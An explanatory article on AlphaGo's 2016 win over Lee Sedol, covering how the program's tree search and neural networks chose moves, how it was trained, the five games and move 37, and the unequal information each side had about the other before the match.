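# AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016: why the match was a milestone and what the unequal information between the two sides implied

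## The 2016 match and how AlphaGo chose its moves

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a computer program from the London company Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol and won four of them. Lee, a South Korean professional, had won 18 world titles and ranks among the strongest players in the history of the game. Go comes from China and is more than 2,500 years old, and for decades computers did worse at it than at any other classic board game. Before AlphaGo, no program had beaten a professional on the full board without a head start. An earlier version of AlphaGo did so in October 2015 against the European champion Fan Hui, a far weaker player than Lee.

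The two sides began the match with very different knowledge. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on positions from about 160,000 recorded human games and then on millions of games it played against itself, far more than any person could play or study. This difference is the experience gap. There was also an opponent-knowledge gap, a difference in what each side could find out about the other's play before the match. Lee had almost no information about the version he was about to face. Players and researchers still disagree about how much these gaps detract from AlphaGo's four-to-one win. Understanding their disagreement requires some knowledge of how Go works and how AlphaGo chose its moves.

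### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points where the lines of a 19-by-19 grid cross. Black goes first. Stones don't move once placed, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points touching the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A group that surrounds two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both in a single turn. The ko rule stops the players from endlessly capturing and recapturing the same stone by requiring the other side to play elsewhere before taking back. In a ko fight, each player therefore looks for threats elsewhere on the board that are too serious for the opponent to ignore.

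The object of Go is to control territory. When neither player sees anything left to gain, both pass, and under the Chinese rules each counts their stones on the board plus the empty points those stones enclose. The higher total wins, and a win by half a point is worth as much as a win by fifty. Players usually put the advantage of moving first at five to seven points, so White, who moves second, gets compensation called komi. In the match with Lee it was 7.5 points, with the half point ruling out a draw.

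Go players measure strength in dan grades. Amateurs and professionals have separate scales, and the top professional grade is 9 dan. Lee was 9 dan and Fan Hui 2 dan. When two players are badly matched, the weaker one can take Black and put extra stones, called handicap stones, on the board before play begins. Among amateurs, one grade of difference corresponds to roughly one stone. Before AlphaGo, the leading programs Zen and Crazy Stone had beaten 9-dan professionals only with a handicap of four or five stones. Lee and AlphaGo played without a handicap.

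Go is also a game of perfect information. Both players can always see the whole board, and there are no dice or hidden cards, so Lee and AlphaGo had the same information about the position throughout all five games. The imbalance was in what each side had learned beforehand about Go and about the other.

### Why a computer cannot try everything

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), DeepMind's account of AlphaGo, starts from the fact that every position in a game of perfect information has an optimal value. This is the result that follows if both sides play perfectly from there on. For a finished game, the optimal value is the actual result. For any other position, one takes the optimal value of the position each legal move leads to, flips its sign (what is good for the opponent is bad for the player to move), and keeps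 the largest number. A computer that could carry this out from the end of the game back to the beginning would never make a mistake.

Go has too many possible lines of play to search them all. If a game offers about b legal moves per turn and lasts about d turns, there are roughly b to the power d ways for it to go. Silver and colleagues give b as about 35 and d as about 80 for chess, and 250 and 150 for Go, which makes about 10^124 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go. Brute force is impractical even for the opening, since there are 361 × 360 × 359 × 358 ways to play the first four moves, or about 16.7 billion. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said during the match that AlphaGo could evaluate 10,000 positions a second, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016). At that speed, checking every way to play the first four moves would take about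 nineteen days.

Chess also has far too many lines of play to search completely, so chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and then score the position with a formula. Even a crude formula helps in chess, since a player who is a rook ahead is usually winning. Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will live, which may be decided by fighting that starts fifty moves later in another corner. Many researchers believed that nobody could write a usable scoring formula for Go.

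A program can score a position without a formula by playing it out. It finishes the game quickly, with more or less random moves for both sides, records who won, and repeats this many times. The share of wins is a rough estimate of who stands better. Alone, this method produced weak amateur play in Go. Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom brought to Go with Crazy Stone in 2006, made it much stronger by recording the results and spending more of the playouts on moves that had done well so far. The best programs of 2015 worked this way, with some help from simple predictors of human moves, and had reached strong amateur level. AlphaGo kept the search and replaced its weak parts with neural networks.

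### One AlphaGo move

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. AlphaGo used two neural networks. The policy network, which DeepMind trained on human games, takes a board position and estimates the probability that a strong human player would choose each legal move. On positions that DeepMind had kept out of the training data, the best version ranked the human's actual move first 57 per cent of the time. The value network, which DeepMind trained on games the program played against itself, takes a position and returns a number between −1, a certain loss, and +1, a certain win.

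A third, much cruder component chose the moves in the playouts. It matched the human move only 24 per cent of the time, but it picked a move in two millionths of a second, about 1,500 times faster than the policy network, which took three thousandths. Speed mattered most here because the program had to play a game to the end thousands of times.

When it is AlphaGo's turn, the current position becomes the root of a tree whose branches are possible moves, replies, replies to the replies and so on. The program then runs a great many simulations. Each one starts at the root and walks down the tree, and at every position on the way it has to pick one move to follow. It picks the move with the highest score under this rule:

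score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the move)

Q is the average result of all earlier simulations that went through the move. P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move. "Total visits" is the number of simulations that have passed through the position so far, and the constant c sets the weight given to exploration. The first term therefore favors moves that have led to good results in earlier simulations. The second is a bonus that starts high for moves with a high P and shrinks each time the search tries them.

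Take c = 1 and a position with 100 visits so far. Two of the legal moves look like this (the other 15 visits went elsewhere):

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 80 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.05 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.63 |

A human is ten times as likely to choose move A as move B, but the search has already tried A 80 times, so A's bonus is almost zero. Move B has done slightly better in its few tries. B scores higher, so the next simulation tries B.

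The simulation continues down the tree until it reaches a position at the edge, which AlphaGo evaluates in two ways. The value network estimates the position's value, and the fast playout component finishes the game and reports +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. AlphaGo averages the two numbers and includes the result in the average of every move along the path. Suppose that below move B the value network gives 0.4 and the playout ends in a win. The result is 0.7, which raises B's Q from 0.55 to 0.575. B still has the higher score, so the next simulation chooses it again. If the playout had ended in a loss, the result would have been −0.3, B's Q would have dropped to about 0.41, and the next simulation would have chosen A. A single playout can change the choice when a move has only five visits, but it barely affects the average after five thousand.

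In the version of AlphaGo that Silver and colleagues describe, the program adds a position to its search tree once more than 40 simulations have passed through the move leading to it. The policy network then assigns probabilities to the possible next moves. As a result, the program searches promising lines deeply and spends almost no simulations on most of the 250 or so legal moves at each turn.

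When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, which is not always the move with the highest Q. If time had run out in the example above, it would have played A, with its 80 visits, although B had the better average. An average over five tries may be luck, and the visit count is less affected by outliers. The two tend to agree because a move that keeps scoring well keeps drawing visits, and the match version searched for longer when they did not. It also went on calculating during the opponent's time and kept the part of the tree below the move actually played.

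In *알파고의 능력은 어디에서 오는가?* ("Where does AlphaGo's ability come from?"), Seokwon Kim (2016), a researcher at South Korea's Software Policy and Research Institute, explains the search step by step and estimates that AlphaGo ran 100,000 to 200,000 simulations in thirty seconds. Hassabis's figure of 10,000 positions a second would give 300,000 in the same time, so the two figures differ but are of the same order of magnitude.

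DeepMind measured what each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing parts and playing the resulting versions against one another, with five seconds a move on a single machine. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79 per cent of games, the full program rated 2,890. With playouts but no value network it rated 2,416, and with the value network but no playouts, 2,177. The policy network alone, playing its first choice without search, rated 1,517. Even the version without playouts was better than every other Go program of the time, the best of which rated 1,929. Weighting the evaluations from the value network and the playouts equally beat the other variants in at least 95 per cent of games, so the two evidently corrected different errors.

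AlphaGo's search used a policy network trained to imitate human moves, so P in the formula describes what a human would be likely to play. This matters for understanding the games with Lee. DeepMind also had a stronger network, which it had trained further by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward, here by winning or losing games) and which beat the imitator more than 80 per cent of the time. But the imitator gave better results inside the search. Silver and colleagues suppose this is because humans consider a varied handful of good moves, while the stronger network had narrowed to a single move.

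The other feature is that a win counts as +1 whatever the margin. A twenty-point win therefore scored no higher than a half-point win, and AlphaGo would choose the narrower win if it was a little safer. Professionals watching the match saw it make slack-looking moves late in games and took some of them for errors. When a program of this kind is ahead, giving up a few points may not reduce its chance of winning.

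All these details come from AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee, which played Lee Sedol in March 2016, was stronger and followed the same general plan, but its exact settings may have differed.

### Hardware

AlphaGo Fan ran on many machines, with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, which are chips suited to the arithmetic of neural networks. This distributed version won 77 per cent of its games against the same program on a single machine. The published figures for the Lee match conflict. Press reports gave 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors, the same as the largest configuration in DeepMind's earlier tests. But Google disclosed in May 2016 that the program had used the company's own specialised chips, called tensor processing units, and later comparisons of the versions list 48 of them for AlphaGo Lee. The machines were in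 the United States and sent their moves to Seoul over the network.

The discrepancy probably matters less than it seems. In DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo Fan, going from 1,202 processors to 1,920, with a proportional increase in graphics processors, added only 28 rating points, enough to win about 54 games in 100 against the smaller set-up. If AlphaGo had become much stronger since October, extra machines of the old kind would explain little of the improvement.

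### The five games

Google DeepMind (2016) announced the conditions on 22 February. AlphaGo and Lee would play five even games at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul between 9 and 15 March, under Chinese rules with 7.5 komi. All five games would be played even if one side won the first three. The winner's prize was one million dollars, which would go to UNICEF and other charities if AlphaGo won. Lee received $150,000 for taking part, plus $20,000 for each game he won. Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and strong amateur player, sat opposite Lee and placed the program's stones on the board.

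Each player had two hours per game, followed by three 60-second periods called byoyomi. A player loses a period only by taking more than a minute over a move, and loses the game by running over in the last period. Fan Hui had played with one hour and three 30-second periods.

Korean professionals normally play under Korean rules with 6.5 komi, but DeepMind had trained the value network on games with 7.5, so its estimates of who was winning assumed that number. Kim reckoned that changing the rules would have meant retraining the program and perhaps taken several months to get back to the same level.

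Every game ended when one side resigned.

| Game | Date (March 2016) | Black | White | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 | AlphaGo | Lee | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 | AlphaGo | Lee | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 280 |

AlphaGo entered a fight early in game 1, although it had played rather calmly against Fan Hui. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, a running account of the match, called the game neck and neck throughout. Lee resigned with almost half an hour left on his clock. In game 3 he played much more in his own style, building a large framework and attacking the AlphaGo stones that entered it. The attack failed, so he started a complicated all-or-nothing ko fight. He lost that too, and AlphaGo won the match.

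Game 4 looked like another win for AlphaGo until Lee found move 78, a wedge into the middle of AlphaGo's area. DeepMind puts the odds of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo answered with a mistake, its position collapsed over the following moves, and Lee won. He had played White, and he asked to play Black in game 5, the last of the match, because he thought a win with Black would be worth more. Hassabis agreed. Early in game 5, AlphaGo made a clear error in the bottom right corner. The American professional Michael Redmond (9 dan) estimated in his commentary that it lost about five points. AlphaGo caught up in a long and very close game. Lee was about two and a half points behind when he resigned, and the British Go Association noted that only half-point moves remained.

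### Move 37

The most famous move of the match was move 37 of game 2, which AlphaGo played as Black. Lee had just put a stone on the right side of the board, on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo replied with a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above Lee's, on the fifth line, to press it down towards the edge. Shoulder hits are common against stones on the third line, but players had learned to avoid them against stones on the fourth. The opponent can push along underneath and collect a wide strip of territory, which seemed to be worth more than the influence over the centre that the shoulder hit gains.

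The policy network had learned the same convention from the human games it was trained on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's page on the project, puts the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Reports from the press room reasonably simplified this to a move that "would never be played by a human player".

The selection rule gives some idea of how AlphaGo could come to play such a move. With the constant that DeepMind published for AlphaGo Fan, c = 5, a move with P = 0.0001 and no visits has a bonus of 0.005 after 100 simulations, which is too small to direct the search to it. After 100,000 simulations the bonus has grown to about 0.16, which can be enough for a first visit in a fairly even position. That visit halves the bonus, so further visits depend mainly on a high Q. Bailey makes the same point in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, arguing that the move must have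 had a very high action value (the Q of the formula) to outweigh its tiny prior probability. The prior came from the human-trained part of the program, and the high action value came from the value network and the playouts. Both the playouts and parts of the search involve chance, so the same program might not choose move 37 every time in the same position.

The professionals commentating live first thought the move was a mistake. Redmond came to call it creative and unique, and said after the game that AlphaGo had made some innovative and dangerous-looking moves work. Lee took an unusually long time to respond to the move. At the press conference that evening, he said he was "quite speechless" and had never felt he was leading. He later said he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

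It is not clear that move 37 won the game, despite its fame. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. He was looking back after ten years at a game he knew his own program had won. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional who reviewed the game at the time, admired the shoulder hit but called Lee's answer "exquisite" and thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame. The live commentators could not tell who was ahead. Hassabis reported on the day that AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances rose through the second half of the game, much of which came well after move 37.

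## What each side had learned before the match and knew about the other

Six weeks before the match, DeepMind published a detailed paper on how it had trained AlphaGo (Silver and colleagues, 2016). The paper covers AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version of the program, and gives the number of games used to train it. DeepMind published less about AlphaGo Lee, the version that played Lee Sedol, but a later paper lists the main changes.

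### Learning from human games

The training began with games from KGS, an internet Go server. DeepMind took 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the server, the top of the amateur scale, and split them into 29.4 million positions, each paired with the move the human played next. In 35.4 per cent of the games one player had a handicap, whereas AlphaGo and Lee would play without one.

The policy network learned from these pairs by supervised learning, which means training on examples with known answers. Each training step changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that makes the human's move more probable:

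change in weights ∝ ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ weights

Here p(a | s) is the probability the network gives to the human's move a in position s. If the network gave that move 10 per cent before a step, it gives it slightly more afterwards and the other moves slightly less, because the probabilities must add up to one. DeepMind ran 340 million such steps on 50 graphics processors, which took about three weeks. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't affect play, so each position served as eight examples.

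The best network was 57 per cent accurate, well above the 44.4 per cent that other research groups had reached. Silver and colleagues found that small gains in accuracy produced large gains in playing strength, but only if the network stayed fast. In matches they used a smaller version that scored 55.4 per cent. The 57 per cent version took more than eleven times as long per position, and with it in the search, AlphaGo won only 5 per cent of its games against the ordinary program.

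Human knowledge entered AlphaGo in two other ways. DeepMind trained the fast playout component separately, on 8 million positions from human games on another server, Tygem. It also gave the networks information beyond the position of the stones, such as the number of liberties of each group and whether a move would succeed in a ladder, a chain of forced captures that can run across the whole board. DeepMind (2017) described these extra inputs as "a small number of hand-engineered features".

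### Learning from self-play

A network that imitates people also imitates their mistakes, so DeepMind copied the policy network and improved the copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played whole games against earlier versions of itself, choosing its moves without search. DeepMind drew each opponent at random from a growing pool of these versions so that the network would not learn to beat only the latest one.

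The rule for changing the weights is almost the same as before:

change in weights ∝ z × ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ weights

The move a is now one the network chose itself, and z is +1 if the network won the game and −1 if it lost. Training makes each of the network's moves a little more likely in the same position after a win and a little less likely after a loss.

This is a crude way to learn, because a player who wins a 200-move game has usually made some bad moves, and the rule rewards those too. But bad moves are more common in lost games than in won ones, so over many games the errors mostly cancel. On a second pass through the training, DeepMind reduced the noise by replacing z with z − v, where v is the value network's estimate for the position. If the network wins from a position with v = 0.9, the factor is only 0.1, since a win was likely anyway, but if it loses, the factor is −1.9. The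 change gave a small improvement.

One run of this training consisted of 10,000 rounds of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, and took a day. Without any search, the resulting network won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations for every move. The best earlier network trained only on human games had won 11 per cent.

Since AlphaGo's search used the imitator instead, the stronger network's main job was to produce games for the value network.

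### Why the human games were too few for the value network

Silver and colleagues tried training the value network on the KGS games, whose results DeepMind already had, but it didn't work.

The network's mean squared error, the average of the squared difference between its prediction and the actual result, was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new positions. The network had largely memorised which side won each training game, and this did not help it predict the results of games it had not seen.

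The failure occurred despite 29.4 million positions to learn from because neighbouring positions from one game differ by a single stone and every position in a game has the same winner. The positions therefore contain only about 160,000 separate results, and a large network can do well on them by recognising which game a position came from. The policy network had much less of this problem, because the right answer changes with every move. The version that scored 55.4 per cent on new positions scored only slightly higher, 58.0 per cent, on its training data.

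DeepMind needed many more games, and it needed to take just one position from each, so it generated over 30 million games by self-play. For each game, the computer drew a random number between 1 and 450. If it drew 120, the imitating network played the first 119 moves for both sides, move 120 was a random legal move, and the stronger network played out the rest. DeepMind kept only the position after move 120 and the final result. The random move led to positions that sensible play would seldom reach, which made the examples more varied.

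After a week of training on these positions, the error was 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions. The gap had almost vanished, so the network now evaluated new positions about as well as the ones it had trained on.

One full pass through training took about a month and used at least 31 million games of self-play. A person who played ten games a day for eighty years would play 292,000. But most of AlphaGo's games were poor by Lee's standards, because the networks played them without search. AlphaGo Fan also learned from only one position and the result in each of the 30 million games that trained its value network.

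### The match against Fan Hui

AlphaGo Fan played Fan Hui at DeepMind's offices in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. DeepMind asked the British Go Association for a referee, whose account appears in the association's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*. To keep conditions natural for Fan Hui, they played on a real board, and Aja Huang placed the program's stones.

AlphaGo and Fan Hui played two games a day. The morning games were the formal match, with an hour for each player plus overtime. In the afternoon games, each player had only three 30-second periods from the first move. Fan Hui had chosen these conditions, and the two sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

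AlphaGo won the formal games against Fan Hui 5–0, the first by two and a half points and the others by resignation. It won the informal games 3–2, losing the afternoon games on the first and last days. Those losses show that a 2-dan professional could beat this version of the program, but five fast games are too few to show that it was weaker at fast play.

DeepMind kept AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui secret until the paper came out on 27 January 2016. The paper gives the moves of all five formal games, but only the results and a single position for the informal ones. AlphaGo won every formal game and lost two informal ones, so the paper left out the moves of its defeats, which would have interested a future opponent most.

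### The version that met Lee

Five months passed between AlphaGo's last game against Fan Hui and its first against Lee. DeepMind did not describe what it had changed until 2017, when Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The paper introduced AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, and listed several differences between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, the versions that had played the two matches.

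The most important change from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee was probably the source of the value network's training games. AlphaGo Fan's value network learned from games that the policy network played alone, without search, while AlphaGo Lee's learned from games that the full program played at high speed, with search. Search makes the play much stronger, so the results were a more reliable guide to which side stood better in a position. DeepMind also repeated the procedure several times. Each better value network made AlphaGo stronger, and the stronger program produced better games for training the next value network.

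Both networks also became larger and went through more training. The whole process took several months. During the match, Google's specialised chips let the program evaluate positions faster.

In DeepMind's later tests, AlphaGo Lee had an Elo rating of 3,739 and AlphaGo Fan 3,144. A 595-point lead means winning about 97 games in 100. The ratings come mostly from games between programs at five seconds a move, and gains against programs may not carry over fully to games against people. Still, AlphaGo Lee was clearly much stronger than AlphaGo Fan, the version in the published games.

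The number of self-play games used to train AlphaGo Lee is less certain. The figures for AlphaGo Fan are a rough minimum, and accounts of the match usually give a figure in the tens of millions.

### What AlphaGo had learned from Lee's games

DeepMind did not train AlphaGo specifically to face Lee. People often claim otherwise, saying that the program had studied thousands of Lee's games or that it could draw on every Go match, commentary and textbook online.

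The human games AlphaGo learned from came from two internet servers. Its networks received only board positions, each paired with the next move or the result, and never a book or a commentary. The program did not look anything up while playing. Many Go programs have an opening book, a stored collection of good early moves, but AlphaGo had none. The human games affected its play only through the networks' weights.

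Some of Lee's games could have been in the training data. KGS ranks accounts by their results, so a professional who played there under a nickname could be among the 6-to-9-dan players. Neither of DeepMind's papers names those players. But a few games by Lee would hardly have mattered, since even 1,000 added to the 160,000 would have made up about 0.6 per cent of the total.

<br>

AlphaGo also had no information about who it was playing. The input that Silver and colleagues describe covers the stones, their liberties, possible captures and ladders, how recently each move was played, and whose turn it is. Given the same position and search results, the program would have chosen the same move against Lee as against a beginner.

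DeepMind could in principle have tuned the program to Lee by finishing the policy network's training on his games alone. The search would then have explored his likely replies more. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues mention no such training in their list of changes, but they present the list as covering only the key differences. The same approach would not have worked for the value network, because training it on even 160,000 games had led to memorisation.

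Professional games do appear in the 2017 paper, which may have added to the confusion. DeepMind used a collection called GoKifu to test how well its newer networks predicted professional moves and results, but the networks did not learn from these games.

Lee had been a professional since 1996, and two decades of his games were publicly available. DeepMind's team could study his style and look for positions he might steer towards, but there is no good evidence that any such study influenced AlphaGo's training.

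### What Lee could find out about AlphaGo

Lee had the 2016 paper and the five formal games against Fan Hui. The paper was unusually open about the method. A reader could learn that AlphaGo resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10 per cent, and that it spent most of its thinking time in the middle of the game. But a player cannot tell from a description of the training which positions the program misjudges, and would need many games or the program itself to find them.

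Lee could not practise against AlphaGo because DeepMind had not released it, and it was still unavailable after the match. In Hassabis's running account, Redmond looks forward to professionals using AlphaGo as a study tool "when it's available for us to play at home".

The five games were also misleading. Experts who reviewed them found mistakes, particularly in the program's judgment of the whole board. Lee rated the program as a top amateur and thought he could give it a handicap of one or two stones. Other leading professionals rated it higher. Ke Jie and Mi Yuting considered it close to professional strength, and Shi Yue thought it had already reached that level.

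A few weeks before the match, Lee predicted that he would win in a landslide, according to the American Go E-Journal (2016) in its report on the press conference on the eve of the match. By the time play began, he was more cautious and thought that winning all five games would be difficult. Jonathan Schaeffer, a Canadian computer scientist known for his work on game-playing programs, also expected Lee to win and compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who lacked experience. Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the two sides had equal chances.

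Lee may have judged the October program fairly accurately from its published games and still badly misjudged the match, because AlphaGo had improved since then. Silver and colleagues equate 230 rating points with roughly one amateur grade, or about one handicap stone, so the 595 points AlphaGo gained between the two versions are worth about two and a half stones. If Lee was one or two stones stronger than AlphaGo Fan, he would have been somewhat weaker than AlphaGo Lee. The conversion is rough, especially at the top level, where the grades are closer together.

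According to the American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries* (2016), DeepMind published three newer games that AlphaGo had played against itself shortly before the match. They came out in September 2016, six months too late for Lee to study them before the match, with analysis by Fan Hui and the 9-dan professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. They were new to the public too, as Huang had announced in July that AlphaGo's games against itself would appear "for the first time ever". It is unclear whether Lee had asked to see any newer games before the match, or whether DeepMind had refused such a request.

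Fan Hui knew more about playing AlphaGo than any other professional, and he later worked with DeepMind. The American Go E-Journal's *Fan Hui 2P* (2016) reported that he spoke for DeepMind at the European Go Congress in July 2016. He is also an author of the 2017 paper, which credits him with working on AlphaGo Zero's evaluation and advising the project. These credits do not cover the months between his match and Lee's, so how much he contributed to the version Lee faced is less certain. The October games seem to have improved his own play. He said they had made him a better player, and by March his world ranking had risen from 633 to around 300.

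Lee's preparation included nothing equivalent to those ten games. He had agreed to the match within minutes of hearing its purpose and conditions, before anyone mentioned a fee. He was still competing in the weeks before the match and won the Myeongin, a major Korean title. This kept him in practice against human players, whose habits he knew.

Lee did much of his research on AlphaGo during the match. One commentator thought his seventh stone in game 1 was a strange move meant to test the program's opening. Yoo Changhyuk, a 9-dan professional, thought Lee tried difficult moves to unsettle AlphaGo in game 1 and then played safe in game 2. Redmond thought Lee had departed from his natural style in both games to look for a weakness. AlphaGo's opening in game 2 also surprised Redmond. He knew from the earlier games that it was strong in the middle game and endgame, and he now found its opening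 just as good. After Lee won game 4, the Korean commentator Song Taegon (9 dan) said Lee could now read AlphaGo better.

AlphaGo probably learned nothing from Lee during the match. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues later tested AlphaGo Zero against "the exact version" that had beaten him, which suggests a single fixed version played all five games.

### The two gaps

AlphaGo had played millions of games, almost all against itself. These games made it better at Go but gave it no information about Lee, so its greater experience was separate from any advantage in knowledge of the opponent. There, its advantage was that Lee had so little to study.

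| Experience gap | Opponent-knowledge gap |
|---|---|
| How many games of Go each side had learned from | What each side could find out about the other's play before the match |
| AlphaGo: about 160,000 human games from KGS, further positions from Tygem, and at least 31 million games of self-play for the October version alone | AlphaGo: no known training on Lee's games and no input that identified the opponent, although DeepMind's staff could study 20 years of his play |
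| Lee: 20 years of professional play and study, with far fewer games than AlphaGo but much stronger opponents than the KGS players | Lee: the January 2016 paper and five formal games by a version rated about 600 points lower, with no newer games published and no chance to practise against the program |
| No human could have closed this gap, since a lifetime is too short for millions of games | DeepMind could have narrowed this gap by releasing recent games or letting Lee play the program beforehand |

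## The case that the match was a milestone

Most AI researchers and professional players considered Lee's defeat a milestone, even though he had known little about his opponent. When the match ended, Hassabis called it "a major milestone for artificial intelligence a decade earlier than many predicted". Defenders of this view can point out that no top professional had ever lost to a computer just because the program was unfamiliar. The professionals who faced earlier programs had probably not studied them closely either, and they still won unless the program started with several extra stones on the board.

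### Computer Go before AlphaGo

The first Go program dates from 1968, and its successors stayed weak for decades. In the late 1990s a strong human could give a program a head start of 25 stones and still win, while handicaps between people rarely exceed nine. Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs had overtaken human beginners by 1987 and then took another thirty years to overtake the best players.

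Progress sped up after 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. In August 2009, the program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, without a handicap, but on a small 9-by-9 board. Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto, at whose university Fuego was developed, describe the win in *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (IEEE Spectrum, July 2014). They rated the best programs as strong amateurs on the full board and noted that progress had slowed again.

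Handicap games show the slowdown. Zen beat the 9-dan professional Takemiya Masaki with a four-stone head start in 2012. Crazy Stone had the same head start when it beat Ishida Yoshio in 2013 and Yoda Norimoto in 2014. The Escapist's *Computer Beats Grandmaster Yoda at Go* reported the win over Yoda. At DeepMind's rough rate of 230 rating points per stone, four stones are worth 920 points, and a player that far behind would win about one even game in 200.

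AlphaGo was far ahead of these programs before it played Lee. In January 2016, Google DeepMind reported that the single-machine version had won 499 of 500 games against the best of them. It also beat them after giving them a four-stone handicap, which is four free moves at the start. Such programs had needed the same handicap against 9-dan professionals, which suggested that AlphaGo was near professional level. The inference is loose, because Takemiya and Ishida were past sixty and results between programs don't fully predict results against people. But anyone could have drawn it before the match, and it pointed to a closer contest than most Go players expected.

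### What people had forecast

When DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues described beating a professional as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". Google DeepMind went further, writing that experts had predicted at least ten more years before a computer could beat one of the elite professionals. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, attributes the same estimate to experts in computer games.

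The best-known source for the ten-year estimate is Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. In *The Mystery of Go* (2014), the journalist Alan Levinovitz asked him when a machine would beat a professional without a handicap. Coulom answered, "I think maybe ten years," and added that he did not like to make predictions. According to the American Go E-Journal, the article came out on 12 May, less than two years before Lee lost.

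Other forecasts differed a good deal. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, pointed out soon after the Fan Hui announcement that nobody had rigorously surveyed expert opinion on Go, and that some people had expected a much earlier date. The table includes two of his examples, Yamashita and Bowling.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast for beating top professionals | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
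| About 2004 | Jonathan Schaeffer | Not in his lifetime | None |
| 2007 | Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of Deep Blue | About ten years | 2017 |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | Four years, from the trend in playing strength | 2015 |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | "Maybe ten years" | 2024 |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling, games researcher | Five years at most | By 2020 |

Hsu's prediction was off by only a year, but he was wrong about the method: he favoured the search technique of chess programs and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would matter much. Schaeffer had changed his mind by July 2014 and thought it plausible that a program would beat the grandmasters soon. "A decade early" is therefore accurate for Coulom and the experts who agreed with him, but it overstates how united the field was.

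AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui still surprised AI researchers. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016), Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, said in January 2016 that her field had expected a computer to win at Go eventually, but not "so soon". Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was also interviewed. He was impressed, but said Fan Hui was so far below the top players that it was hard to tell whether the win mattered as much as Garry Kasparov's defeat at chess in 1997. He also noted that Fan Hui had not won a single formal game, and said he would not bet on human supremacy lasting much longer.

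Go players were more confident of a human win. Lee said in January that he had heard the program was "surprisingly strong and getting stronger", but that he could win "at least this time", according to *Game over?* (2016), an AFP report. Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, predicted a human win by 5–0 or 4–1, according to a memo written after game 2 by Hyung Gu Lynn, a scholar of Korea. Lynn also recorded that Iyama Yuta, Japan's best player, called the results so far "frightening". Even then, Ke Jie gave himself a 60 to 70 per cent chance against AlphaGo. He played a later version in May 2017 and lost all three games.

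Schaeffer also expected Lee to win, so players were not the only ones who were wrong. AI researchers had already been surprised in January, when they learned that a program had reached professional level years before many of them expected. The surprise in March was that most of the Go world had misjudged a program whose games it had already seen. This was partly due to the gap in what each side knew about its opponent, because the published games came from a weaker version of AlphaGo.

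### Judgement learned from data

When IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, it scored positions with a formula that engineers and chess experts had worked out by hand. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto note that the same approach worked in draughts and Othello.

The approach that worked in chess failed in Go. In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, Schaeffer explained that in chess "you can put in a small amount of knowledge" and get a strong program, but in Go you can't. Go players draw on extensive experience, much of it about patterns that are hard to turn into rules. AlphaGo's value network learned that kind of knowledge from its training games, without anyone programming in details such as the value of a wall facing the centre.

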